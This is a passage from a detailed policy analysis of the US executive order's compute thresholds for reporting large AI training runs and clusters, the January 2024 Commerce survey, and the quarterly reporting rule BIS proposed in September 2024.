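This is just above the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is well below it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The smaller model easily has the "tens of billions" of parameters that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model required, but its training used only 38 percent of the operations needed to reach the compute threshold. Its developer would have to train it on more than 41 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold.

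The estimate should count only the parameters that the model uses for each token. A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only some parts of its network, so most of its parameters are inactive for any given token. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, about a tenth of the threshold. Its developer would not have to report it, while a company that trained a trillion-parameter model on the same number of tokens using every parameter would.

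In the first example, the company could easily stay under the threshold by cutting its training data from 17 trillion tokens to 16.6 trillion, which brings the total down to 9.96 × 10^25. Trimming 2 percent of the data would probably lose very little performance. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned in Henshall's article that a threshold could encourage companies to seek similar performance with less compute, particularly if they feared for their trade secrets. But with the compute used in the largest training runs doubling every six to ten months, a leading developer that stayed below 10^26 would soon be competing against models trained with several times as much.

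### How many chips reach the cluster threshold

The estimate for a cluster starts from the chip maker's published speeds. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, the most important AI chip when Biden signed the order, lists the faster version at 1,979 trillion OP/s for 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion OP/s for 8-bit. The number of bits, or precision, is the amount of memory the chip uses for each number. With fewer bits, the chip stores each number less exactly but processes more numbers per second.

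Both speeds have an asterisk beside them. A version of the datasheet with rounded figures, from NVIDIA (2024), has a footnote explaining that the marked speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it. The speed without sparsity, which engineers call the dense speed, is therefore about 990 trillion OP/s at 16 bits. Dividing 10^20 by that figure gives about 101,000 chips. The other conventions give much smaller clusters:

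| Precision | Chips needed at dense speed | Chips needed if sparsity counts |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 101,000 | About 50,500 |
| 8-bit | About 50,500 | About 25,300 |

The order did not specify the numerical precision to use or whether to count sparsity, so its cluster threshold could have meant anything from about 25,000 to 101,000 H100s. Fist estimated around 50,000 state-of-the-art chips in the CNAS annotations, which matches either 16-bit speed with sparsity or 8-bit speed without it. BIS's proposal would have excluded sparsity, narrowing the range to between about 50,000 and 101,000.

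No cluster works at its theoretical maximum for a whole training run. Chips wait for data, machines fail, and engineers stop the run to fix problems. Utilization is the share of the theoretical maximum that the developer actually gets. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster exactly at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

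Fist assumed 30 percent utilization and got about 40 days. Either way, the two thresholds fit each other well, since a cluster at its threshold can train a model at the 10^26 threshold in about a month. This assumes the same precision throughout. If the owner rates 50,500 chips at their 8-bit speed but a developer trains on them at 16-bit precision, the run takes about 58 days.

Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, used the same arithmetic in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* to estimate that 10^26 operations would take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost about $69 million. The estimate assumes H100s running at dense 8-bit speed and 40 percent utilization, rented at $2 per chip-hour. At 16-bit precision, the same number of operations would cost about twice as much, roughly $140 million.

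The biological threshold was far cheaper to reach. On Clark's other assumptions, 10^23 operations at 16-bit precision take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost about $140,000. A thousand chips would finish in three days. A well-funded university laboratory could cross this threshold, while the general one applied only to developers with very large budgets. This may be part of the reason BIS wanted to handle the biological threshold separately.

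A cluster below the threshold can also train a model above it. Fist notes that the training just takes longer, and the delay can be short. With 90,000 H100s at dense 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilization, a developer would need about 32.5 days to perform 10^26 operations, three or four days more than with a cluster at the threshold. This made no difference for an American developer, who still had to report the model.

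Section 4.2(c)(iii), the order's separate provision on foreign customers of American cloud providers, used the same numbers but joined them with "and". Until Commerce set other conditions, a foreign customer's model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster above the speed and network thresholds. A foreign company could rent the 90,000 chips and train for a few extra days, and its cloud provider would have nothing to report. This looks like a drafting mistake, or at least a poor choice, for a provision meant to reveal what foreign developers were doing.

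### Where the text leaves the count unclear

The order defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value in memory, and the usual estimate of training compute does not count assignments. Read literally, the definition would raise a training run's total by an amount that depends on how the software moves its numbers around. BIS's proposal instead referred to "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples, which left open what else might count.

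Work that the hardware does twice raises a similar problem. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. If the software repeats the whole forward calculation, each parameter takes part in eight operations per token instead of six. A run of 8 × 10^25 operations by the usual estimate then requires almost 1.07 × 10^26 on the hardware. The order referred to the quantity of computing power used in training, so the higher figure seems closer to its wording. Many engineers would give the lower one, because repeated work does not make the model better.

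#### Numerical precision

An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same toward a model's total as an operation on 32-bit numbers. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may finish a run in half the time, but the number of operations and the reporting status stay the same.

The cluster threshold is harder to apply because the hardware's maximum speed depends on numerical precision. A cluster of 60,000 H100s can reach about 5.9 × 10^19 OP/s at 16 bits, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits, which is above it. The phrase "theoretical maximum" supports using the faster figure, provided that developers can train models at that precision. On this reading, an existing cluster could become reportable with no added chips once developers learned to train models in a new, less precise number format.

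#### Abandoned runs

Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model, finds a fault in the data, starts again from scratch and uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the version it keeps. The two attempts total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but the order's threshold concerned "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. The finished model is probably below the threshold because it uses nothing from the first attempt. If the developer had instead restarted from a copy saved halfway through the first attempt, the operations up to that point should presumably count, because they contributed to the final weights.

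Under the proposed rule, conducting a training run would have triggered the reporting requirement. This makes the rule simpler in one respect, since a company that abandoned a run after passing 10^26 operations would have had to report it even if it produced no usable model. But BIS did not say whether restarting a run begins a new one or continues the old one. It also did not mention the smaller experiments that developers conduct to choose settings for the main run.

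#### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly use existing models to generate training data for new ones. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, because it does not require the backward pass used in training. If a company uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to generate five trillion tokens, it uses about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4 percent of the threshold, before training the new model begins.

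BIS proposed to define training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power". The model that writes the text is not learning, so this work probably falls outside the definition. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the training software strengthens the successful ones, is harder to classify. BIS expressly included a form of it in the definition. A company could argue that only the later adjustments to the weights count, but the better reading also counts producing the answers, because without them the model has nothing to learn from. If a developer generates many long answers, counting that work could push a run over the threshold.

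#### Later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. BIS's definition of training covered it but didn't settle whether its operations should be added to those of the original run. If one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24, the resulting model has used 1.01 × 10^26 operations. Under the order's wording, the second company has a model above the threshold, even though it performed about 6 percent of the operations. Under the proposed rule, neither company has conducted a run above 10^26 unless BIS treats the two stages as one.

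The order's wording also meant that if a developer published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, every fine-tuned version would count as such a model. Scharre notes in the CNAS annotations that modifying a finished model can cost a few hundred dollars, so the interim threshold, taken literally, might have required reports from small companies that had never owned a large computer. BIS avoided this by counting training runs instead of models, since a modification that cheap uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. However, a developer could then divide its training into stages and argue that each was a separate run.

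#### Large models that are not dual-use

The mismatch between the compute threshold and the dual-use definition would have mattered to a company that trained, say, a weather model with 1.02 × 10^26 operations. BIS's explanation of its proposed thresholds covered only "a dual-use foundation model training run", but the text of the regulation covered "any AI model training run". The regulation's text would normally prevail, so a careful lawyer would have told the company to notify BIS. The burden would have been small, because three of the four topics BIS planned to ask about concerned dual-use foundation models, and the company could have answered that it had none.

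The biological threshold is a reason to read the order's "any model" literally. A protein model with 10 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which crosses that threshold. But it arguably lacks the "tens of billions" of parameters that the dual-use definition requires, and a model that works only with proteins hardly meets the definition's requirement of being applicable across a wide range of contexts. If developers had to report only the biological models that met the full definition, the lower threshold would have covered almost none of the narrow models it seems to have been written for.

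## The January 2024 survey and the companies it covered

BIS seems to have used its authority over AI developers only once, in a mandatory survey. Its fullest public description of the survey is a few lines in the September 2024 Federal Register notice that proposed quarterly reporting. According to the notice, BIS issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". BIS also explained what the new rule would require of companies that had completed the survey, so at least some must have answered.

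BIS didn't say how many companies it surveyed, which ones they were, what it asked or how many replied. Officials, lawyers and journalists have provided some of these details, but their accounts don't always match.

### What officials said that month

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey at Stanford University's Hoover Institution on the day BIS says it was released. She said Commerce was using the Defense Production Act to make companies tell it "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data for review. According to the news article *OpenAI and other tech giants will have warn US government*, she gave no start date and did not say what the government might do with the information.

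The survey probably went out on 26 January, the date that BIS, which ran it, gave in an official notice. Reuters' *White House AI council meets Monday as legislative action stalls* reported that Commerce was still planning to send the requests "soon", but Raimondo may have spoken to Reuters before the survey went out. She said companies would have 30 days to respond. If the 30 days ran from 26 January, the answers were due on 25 February.

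Raimondo also told Reuters that any company unwilling to comply would be "a red flag for me". No company has publicly refused, and a court case to enforce a subpoena would have been hard to keep secret.

The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), published on Monday 29 January, reported that agencies had completed every task the order set for the first 90 days. It said Commerce had compelled developers of the most powerful systems to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results", as well as large computing clusters. It did not mention that Commerce had done this with a survey. The law firm Mayer Brown worked that out from the proposed rule in September and reported it in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

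The survey bound only the companies that received it, and the order itself gave instructions to Commerce rather than to developers. A developer that BIS had not contacted therefore had no duty to report, however large its model. The White House made the new duty sound broader than this.

The order had also called for information "on an ongoing basis", and Raimondo's phrase "every time" described a continuing duty. BIS may have told survey recipients to send updates, but it didn't mention such an instruction in the notice. Instead, it proposed that the surveyed companies report any additions or changes since the survey, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS had already been collecting updates.

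Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked how agencies carried out the order, was more cautious than the White House. It listed the reporting requirements for models and clusters as "in progress", because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply and because full implementation would need continuing collection and evaluation. It also cited resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. By 31 May 2024, it had found no further conclusive evidence. Its assessment seems fairer than the White House's. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security called the January exercise a "pilot survey" in its press release for the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). A pilot survey can be mandatory, but it does not seem enough to complete an order for ongoing reports.

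### Who received it and what it asked

BIS has not explained how it identified the recipients, but doing so would not have been very difficult. Fifteen companies had signed the White House's voluntary commitments by September 2023, several developers had announced that they were working on larger models, and anyone planning a run near 10^26 operations needed tens of thousands of chips from a small number of suppliers. But BIS could have missed a company that rented its machines and made no public announcements.

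It is even less clear which cluster owners BIS surveyed. Companies had to report a cluster whether or not they trained models, yet BIS described the survey's recipients as model developers. Stanford HAI noted that Raimondo had not explicitly mentioned clusters in her announcement. According to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the proposed rule, Commerce had collected initial responses from "major AI developers and compute providers". These accounts are compatible if BIS surveyed companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop models and also rent out computing power. A company with a large cluster and no models of its own may not have received the survey.

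BIS does not appear to have published the questionnaire. It described the information it collected as responsive to section 4.2(a), so the questions presumably covered the topics listed in the order, which were planned and ongoing training, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests. Wilson Sonsini used the January surveys, along with the notice and background information from BIS, to predict what BIS would ask under the new rule. This suggests that some lawyers outside the government knew roughly what the survey contained.

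The secrecy about the questions is a little surprising. Section 705(d) protects what companies tell the government, and a blank form contains no company's information. In the same Federal Register notice, BIS directed readers to a public website with earlier surveys made under its general clearance for industrial studies and their background materials. If BIS had published the AI questionnaire, outsiders could have judged whether BIS was asking sensible questions about dangerous capabilities.

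The answers on red-team testing were probably uneven. BIS sent the survey six months before NIST's testing guidance was due, and some people working with NIST told a reporter that NIST lacked the money or expertise to do the job adequately. In the meantime, companies had to disclose only the tests they had chosen to run. If one developer had spent weeks having biologists question its model and another had run a short multiple-choice test, both could truthfully have reported results on biological weapons, but BIS would have struggled to compare them.

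There is very little evidence of how BIS used the answers. They may have helped it design the quarterly scheme, as the word "pilot" implies, but BIS did not attribute any feature of the proposed rule to the survey.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, does not mention a second AI survey. Under industrial base assessments, it lists new work on the munitions supply chain and on the chemicals used to make medicines, but not the separate survey of biological models that BIS had promised in September 2024.

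### Attempts to obtain the records

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns against what it sees as abuse of presidential emergency powers, began requesting records ten weeks before the survey. On 14 November 2023 it sent separate requests to Commerce and NIST under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency and normally gives the agency 20 working days to respond. The foundation said in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023) that it wanted to know why the administration had invoked emergency powers over AI.

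The foundation asked Commerce for records showing its statutory authority to demand reports from developers. It also asked for emails of Raimondo, her deputy and several other officials that contained certain combinations of keywords. One keyword was "4555", section 705's number in the U.S. Code, so the foundation had identified the right provision ten months before BIS confirmed it. The request to NIST mostly concerned the new US AI Safety Institute, which had little to do with the survey.

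According to the complaint filed by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), Commerce acknowledged the request within a day and extended its own deadline by ten working days, to 28 December. It declined to search the emails of staff with "supervisory responsibilities" for section 4.2 unless the foundation supplied names or job titles, which an outsider had no easy way of knowing. NIST's deadline passed on 13 December. Neither agency had produced any records when the foundation sued them both in the federal district court in Washington.

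The court stamped the complaint on 10 January 2024, sixteen days before BIS issued the survey. The foundation's announcement, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), is dated 26 January and describes the suit as filed "today", which makes the suit look like a response to the survey. However, the requests covered records created up to the day each agency began its search. If Commerce began late enough, it would also have had to search officials' emails about the survey. The foundation did not specifically ask for the companies' answers.

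No records from the suit appear to have become public. Nine months after suing, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) announced its opposition to the proposed rule without mentioning any. If Commerce did release records, the foundation apparently did not find them useful for that argument.

In *AI disclosures*, another request, dated 23 July 2024, Holmes (2024) asked for everything that companies had sent to Commerce under section 4.2. He named Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other companies that had made disclosures. His list of likely survey recipients is sensible, but it is his own, and the government has not confirmed it. He sent the request to NIST, although BIS had run the survey.

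BIS would probably have refused to release the answers anyway. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information and information that another statute requires an agency to withhold, and BIS treats every survey response as confidential.

### Between zero and 15 companies

The closest thing to an official count is BIS's estimate in the Federal Register notice that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. BIS made the estimate to satisfy the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which requires an agency to analyze a rule's effects on small businesses unless it certifies that the rule will not significantly affect many of them. BIS counted a business as small if it had no more than $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. It described all the companies in its estimate as well-resourced technology companies, so their exact number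 did not matter for this purpose.

The range still looks odd, because BIS had legally required the most likely companies to answer its questions seven months earlier. BIS did not explain the range, but several reasons are plausible. With so few companies, a precise number might have revealed something about their confidential answers. Some of those answers were also out of date by September. Finally, it was unclear which clusters met the threshold, because that depended on how the owner measured the chips' speed. On the strictest reading, quite possibly no company had reached it.

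The phrase "models and computing clusters" is also ambiguous. Read strictly, it might refer only to companies that exceeded both thresholds. Wilson Sonsini took it to mean companies with models *or* clusters above the thresholds, which makes more sense because exceeding either one would have triggered a report.

The estimate covers companies that had already passed a threshold, but BIS sent the survey to companies developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, so the estimate does not show how many companies received it. For example, BIS could have surveyed 20 companies of which three exceeded a threshold, or five of which none did. The estimate's upper figure matches the number of companies that had signed the voluntary commitments, but this is probably a coincidence, because the signatories included companies such as Palantir, which was not known for training very large models.

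BIS also stated that the order's minimum compute threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It must have meant the 10^26 threshold, because the order's lowest threshold was 10^23, for biological models, and many general models had passed that level long before.

It cited as evidence not the survey but *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, an April 2024 article by Rahman, Owen and You of Epoch AI. The agency could not disclose what companies had told it, so this was a natural choice, but the article was five months old. If the compute used for the largest models was doubling every six to ten months, it would have grown by roughly 40 to 80 percent in that time.

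BIS's statement also covers only models "in use", which excludes those still in training or awaiting release. One or more companies could have used well over 10^26 operations on an unreleased model by September 2024 without making the statement false. Unreleased models were the ones the government most wanted to hear about.

### Surveying companies before they crossed the threshold

The reporting duty covered planned models as well as finished ones, so BIS could ask questions before a model above 10^26 operations was finished. For example, a developer that had ordered 50,000 chips and budgeted for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations had something to report months before the run began. The news article on Raimondo's remarks noted that the government might be the first to learn when OpenAI really began working on GPT-5. The separate duty to report computing clusters could apply before the owner had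 decided what to train.

BIS could also use its ordinary power to survey an industry, which does not depend on the order's thresholds. The interim thresholds set the minimum that Commerce had to collect, so a company that received the survey could not refuse to answer simply because its largest model had used only 5 × 10^25 training operations.

This flexibility partly addresses a criticism from Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He told the same reporter that a model could be dangerous without crossing a compute threshold. A threshold rule would miss such a model, but BIS could still have surveyed its developer if the agency knew about the model and could connect its questions to national defense. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, defended the requirement as proportionate, arguing that companies were spending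 billions on training and their chief executives were warning of superintelligence within a couple of years.

One survey could give the government a reasonable picture of the industry in early 2024, but companies' plans change quickly, and the results were already going out of date when BIS proposed to replace the survey with regular reports. Suppose a developer told BIS in February 2024 that its next run would use 8 × 10^25 operations, then bought more chips in June and raised the figure to 1.5 × 10^26. The survey would have recorded only the smaller figure. It would also have missed a company founded in March.

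### How coverage would have grown

BIS expected more companies to pass the thresholds over the next few years. If it had left the 10^26 threshold in place, ordinary growth in training compute would have carried one developer after another past it. The table applies doubling times of six and ten months to four hypothetical developers that differ in the size of their largest training run in January 2024.

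| Largest run in January 2024 | Doublings needed to reach 10^26 | Date if compute doubles every 6 months | Date if it doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 operations | 1 | July 2024 | November 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 2 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
| 1.25 × 10^25 | 3 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| 10^24 | 6.6 | May 2027 | July 2029 |

The last row is probably optimistic, because these doubling times describe the largest models and few small developers can raise money fast enough to keep up for long. The first three rows are more realistic. A company at one-eighth of the threshold when BIS sent its survey could still cross it within about 1.5 to 2.5 years.

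Epoch AI estimated that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained both Grok 3, released in February 2025, and Grok 4, released that July, with several times the threshold of 10^26 operations. Grok 3 came out about four weeks after Trump revoked the order, so xAI must have done much of the training while the order was in force. Commerce was supposed to learn about such runs in advance. It is not public whether BIS ever surveyed xAI, and Holmes did not include the company in his list.

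Clusters grew at a similar pace. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled about every nine months since 2019. The largest they identified, as of March 2025, was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 AI chips. If each chip performed like an H100, the cluster's theoretical maximum was about 2 × 10^20 OP/s at 16-bit precision without sparsity. That is twice the order's threshold, even by the least inclusive way of counting operations. They projected that if the trend continued, the leading system in 2030 would reach 2 × 10^22 OP/s, or 200 times the threshold.

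A cluster at one-eighth of the threshold in January 2024 would have needed three doublings to reach it, which would take 27 months at one doubling every nine months. By spring 2026, the duty to report clusters could therefore have applied to companies that were far below the threshold when BIS sent the survey.

There are no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. Their developers do not disclose how many operations they used in training, and outside researchers have little basis for an estimate without the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of the training run. The leading models very probably exceed 10^26 operations, since Grok 3 was already well above that, but nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many do or by how much.

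## The quarterly reporting procedure proposed in September 2024

The September 2024 proposal would have required companies to decide for themselves whether they had anything to report and, if so, to notify BIS every quarter. Under BIS's existing survey regulations, companies had to respond only after BIS issued a survey, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), a law firm's guide to the proposal.

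BIS proposed to add the new duty to those regulations as section 702.7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It never adopted the section, so no company ever owed it a quarterly notification. If BIS had adopted the text it published in the Federal Register, a company would have had to:

1. Decide whether it was a "covered U.S. person".
2. Check whether it was engaged in an applicable activity or planned to be within six months. The two applicable activities were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations and acquiring a cluster above the proposed speed and networking thresholds.
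3. If so, email BIS by the next filing date, which was always 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October.
4. Answer BIS's questions within 30 calendar days of receiving them.
5. Correct an incomplete notification or answer within 14 calendar days of hearing from BIS.
6. Answer any clarifying questions within seven calendar days.
7. Once the activity stopped, affirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had none to report.

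BIS wanted timely information and thought a regular schedule would help companies plan their reports. It asked the public whether another frequency would work better.

### Covered U.S. persons

The definition covered any entity organized under the laws of the United States or of a jurisdiction within it. A startup incorporated in Delaware, a private university and the American subsidiary of a Japanese manufacturer would all have met it. It also covered U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they lived, and any individual located in the United States. BIS defined "company" to include nonprofit organizations, academic institutions and research centers.

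The proposal also covered the foreign branches of American companies. A branch is part of the company itself, so if a Delaware corporation opened an office in London and trained a model there, it would have had to report the run. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company formed under another country's law. Winston & Strawn and another law firm, Steptoe (2024), both noticed that the proposal did not mention subsidiaries, and Steptoe inferred that they fell outside the definition. That is probably right, but training through a subsidiary would not have been a very safe way for American companies to avoid reporting. If executives in California planned and directed a run that a British subsidiary carried out, BIS could have argued that the American parent was conducting it.

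Both firms also describe entities located in the United States as covered, wherever they were organized. The proposed text is narrower because it refers to "any person (individual) located in the United States", and the word in brackets seems to exclude organizations. On that reading, a French company with an office in Boston but no American subsidiary would not have been a covered person, although the people working in that office would have been.

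The proposed rule covered individuals more broadly than the order required. Biden had told Commerce to collect information about models from companies, and he mentioned individuals only in the duty to report clusters. BIS applied one definition, which included individuals, to both duties. Hardly anyone can personally afford a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, so the effect on individuals depended mainly on whether an employee "conducts" a run. BIS did not say whether an American engineer at a foreign laboratory would have to report her employer's plans. However, it counted only companies when it estimated how many respondents would exceed the thresholds, which suggests that it wanted reports from the organizations in charge.

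### The first email and the questions that followed

The notification could have been short. A company would have had to identify its applicable activities, but Steptoe concluded that it could do this in fairly general terms, without a standard form.

It would have been harder to decide when an idea had become a plan, since a company may reserve chips for a large training run months before its board approves the money. BIS included a definition of "knowledge" from its export regulations, where it includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen. Winston & Strawn called this "ominous" and warned that companies might face a high burden to alert the government in advance. However, the paragraphs that set out the duties don't use the word "knowledge", so the definition would have had no clear effect. It may have been left over from an earlier draft.

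After receiving a notification, BIS would have sent questions that had to cover four topics: the order's three subjects (training activities, model weights and red-team results) and any other information on the models' safety and reliability or on national security risks.

The questions "may not be limited to" these topics, so BIS could have asked about others. It would have had to in order to learn much about clusters, which none of the four topics mentions. A company that owned a cluster but developed no models could have answered "not applicable" to most questions on the listed topics, even though the order required details of its cluster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, recommended adding a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters.

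BIS set no deadline for sending its questions. If a company had filed on 15 January 2025 and BIS had sent questions on 27 January, the answers would have been due on 26 February. If BIS had told the company on 5 March that an answer was missing, the company would have had until 19 March to resubmit. Answers to clarifying questions sent on 24 March would have been due on 31 March, about two weeks before the next notification. A company with a complicated project could therefore have spent most of each quarter dealing with BIS. The proposal let companies ask for more time to answer clarifying questions, but did not mention extensions of the 30-day and 14-day deadlines. BIS could also have kept returning an incomplete submission, with a new 14-day deadline each time.

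None of these steps would have delayed the training itself, since BIS, as Steptoe noted, could only have collected information.

#### Failure to file

BIS did not propose new penalties, so Winston & Strawn doubted that the rule would have "significant bite". Mayer Brown and Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024) both assumed that the existing penalties for ignoring a BIS survey would apply, because the new section would have been part of the same regulations. Ignoring a survey can lead to a subpoena and, if the failure is willful, a fine or prison.

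That reading seems right, but enforcement would have been harder than with a survey. BIS knows which companies have failed to return a survey because it has a list of recipients. Under the proposal, it might not have known that a company planning a secret training run existed. To prosecute, the government would have had to show that the company understood it had to file and chose not to.

### A training run planned for June to August 2025

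Suppose that BIS had adopted the proposal before January 2025 and that the order had remained in force. A company plans one run of 2 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 June 2025 and ending on 31 August. It has no other applicable activity then or later. The company would not have had to mention the run on 15 October 2024 even if the rule had already applied, because the six months after that date ended on 15 April. Its duties begin with the next filing date:

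| Filing date | What the company files | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Notification | Training starts before 15 July |
| 15 April 2025 | Notification | The whole run falls before 15 October |
| 15 July 2025 | Notification | Training is under way |
| 15 October 2025 | First affirmation | Training has ended and the company plans no more |
| 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October 2026 | Second to fifth affirmations | No activity |
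| 15 January 2027 | Sixth affirmation | No activity |
| 15 April 2027 | Seventh and last affirmation | No activity |

A three-month run would have led to ten filings over 27 months, though the last seven would have been brief emails. BIS would have sent questions after each of the three notifications.

The seven quarters had to be consecutive. If the company had decided in 2026 to train another model above the threshold, it would have gone back to filing notifications and later started a new series of seven affirmations. The affirmations would have ended only for companies that stopped training at this scale for nearly two years, so a developer that conducted one such run every year would never have completed the series. BIS would have learned very little from the last few emails sent by companies that completed it.

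Fine-tuning could have changed the calendar, because BIS's definition of training included it and developers usually fine-tune a model after the main stage of training. Suppose the company spends September to November teaching its new model to follow instructions, using far fewer than 10^26 operations. If this is a separate run, it is below the threshold and the calendar stays the same. If it is a continuation of the summer's run, training is still under way on 15 October, so the company owes a fourth notification and its seven affirmations run from 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027. Many developers keep adjusting a model after release, and treating every adjustment as part of the original run would have kept them filing notifications for as long as they maintained the model.

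### Whether companies had to report the past quarter

The calendar follows the proposed regulation's emphasis on current and planned activities. The regulation would have required companies to identify activities planned for the six months after each notification, and its only example concerned future plans. In the preamble, the explanation printed before a regulation's text, BIS instead described quarterly reports on activities "that occurred during that quarter" or that companies planned for the following six months.

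Lawyers disagreed about whether the quarterly notifications would cover past activities. Arnold & Porter and Steptoe told clients that notifications would cover the past quarter as well as the next six months, and *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) also described the required information as backward- and forward-looking. Winston & Strawn described only planned activities, as did Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

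BIS probably intended each filing to cover the quarter that had just ended, since it labeled the 15 April filing "Q1" and the 15 July filing "Q2". The regulation also refers to "the quarter covered by a notification". And a company that "engages in" training in May could be said to have done so "on a quarterly basis" when it files in July, though the wording is strained. Companies should not have to infer what a filing covers from labels, because the reporting duty is backed by criminal penalties.

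If the company in the example had been required to report on the past quarter, its filing on 15 October 2025 would have been a fourth notification, because it trained its model in July and August. Its affirmations would then have run from 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027.

The extra notification would have mattered because BIS could have asked questions after it. If companies reported only current and planned activities, the last set of questions would have followed the 15 July notification, and answers might well have been due in August, before the model was finished. The company would have done much of its red-team testing in September and October, and on 15 October it could have truthfully affirmed that it had no applicable activities. BIS could have delayed its July questions until the tests were complete, or sent a separate survey, but it would not have received the results automatically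 under the quarterly procedure. A fourth notification would have prompted new questions at about the right time.

A short training run could also have escaped a purely forward-looking reporting duty. If a company decided on 20 April to train a model from 1 May to 30 June, it would have had no plan to report on 15 April and would have finished by the next filing on 15 July. A company is unlikely to plan a run this large in ten days, but it could plan one just below the threshold and enlarge it at the last minute. MIRI suggested that companies report such unexpected decisions promptly, for example within one business week, partly to discourage them from starting risky runs just after filing. Requiring companies to report on the past quarter would have revealed the run in July, but only after it had ended.

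BIS also gave two different end dates for the six-month planning period. One passage of the preamble counts the six months from the end of the quarter, while the regulation counts them from the filing date. For the filing due on 15 April, the period ends on 30 September under the preamble and on 15 October under the regulation. A run due to start on 8 October would therefore have had to be reported in April under the regulation but not under the preamble.

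#### Updates and affirmations

In the preamble, BIS said that companies that had completed the January 2024 survey would have to report only changes since then, and that its reporting system would let a company with nothing new send a simple notice. The proposed section includes neither arrangement. BIS could have put both in its instructions to companies, but a cautious lawyer would have wanted them in the regulation.

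The two texts also differ on what a company affirms. Under the regulation, it affirms that it has no applicable activities, while under the preamble it affirms that it has no additions, updates or changes to the information in its last report. A company that finished its training run in August and moved the model's weights to another company's servers in November could affirm in January that it had no applicable activities, but not that its information was unchanged. The preamble's version would have been much more useful to BIS, since weights can be stolen long after training ends.

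The proposed regulation would have required quarterly affirmations only after a person had filed a notification. In the preamble, BIS described the requirement more broadly, writing that covered persons with nothing to report would only have to affirm that fact each quarter. Read literally, this would have required every American citizen to send four emails a year.

#### Clusters already in operation

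For clusters, the applicable activity was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one above the threshold. All three phrases describe getting a cluster, whereas the order had used "possess", which also covers continuing to own one. A company that had built its cluster in 2023 could therefore have argued that it had nothing to notify BIS of, although the preamble indicates that the agency expected reports from companies that already had clusters.

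It was also unclear what a company had to file after its first report. Suppose a company reported in January 2025 that it planned to acquire a large cluster, and took delivery in March. By 15 July the purchase would be complete and, under the regulation's wording, the company might have to affirm that it had no applicable activities even though the cluster was running. The preamble, however, suggests that the company should keep reporting for as long as it meets the requirements.

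The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to clarify this. CCIA proposed letting companies affirm that a model or cluster they had already reported was still in operation. This would have been a sensible fix, because BIS would have kept an accurate list of clusters without owners having to describe the same machines four times a year.

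### The estimate of 5,000 hours

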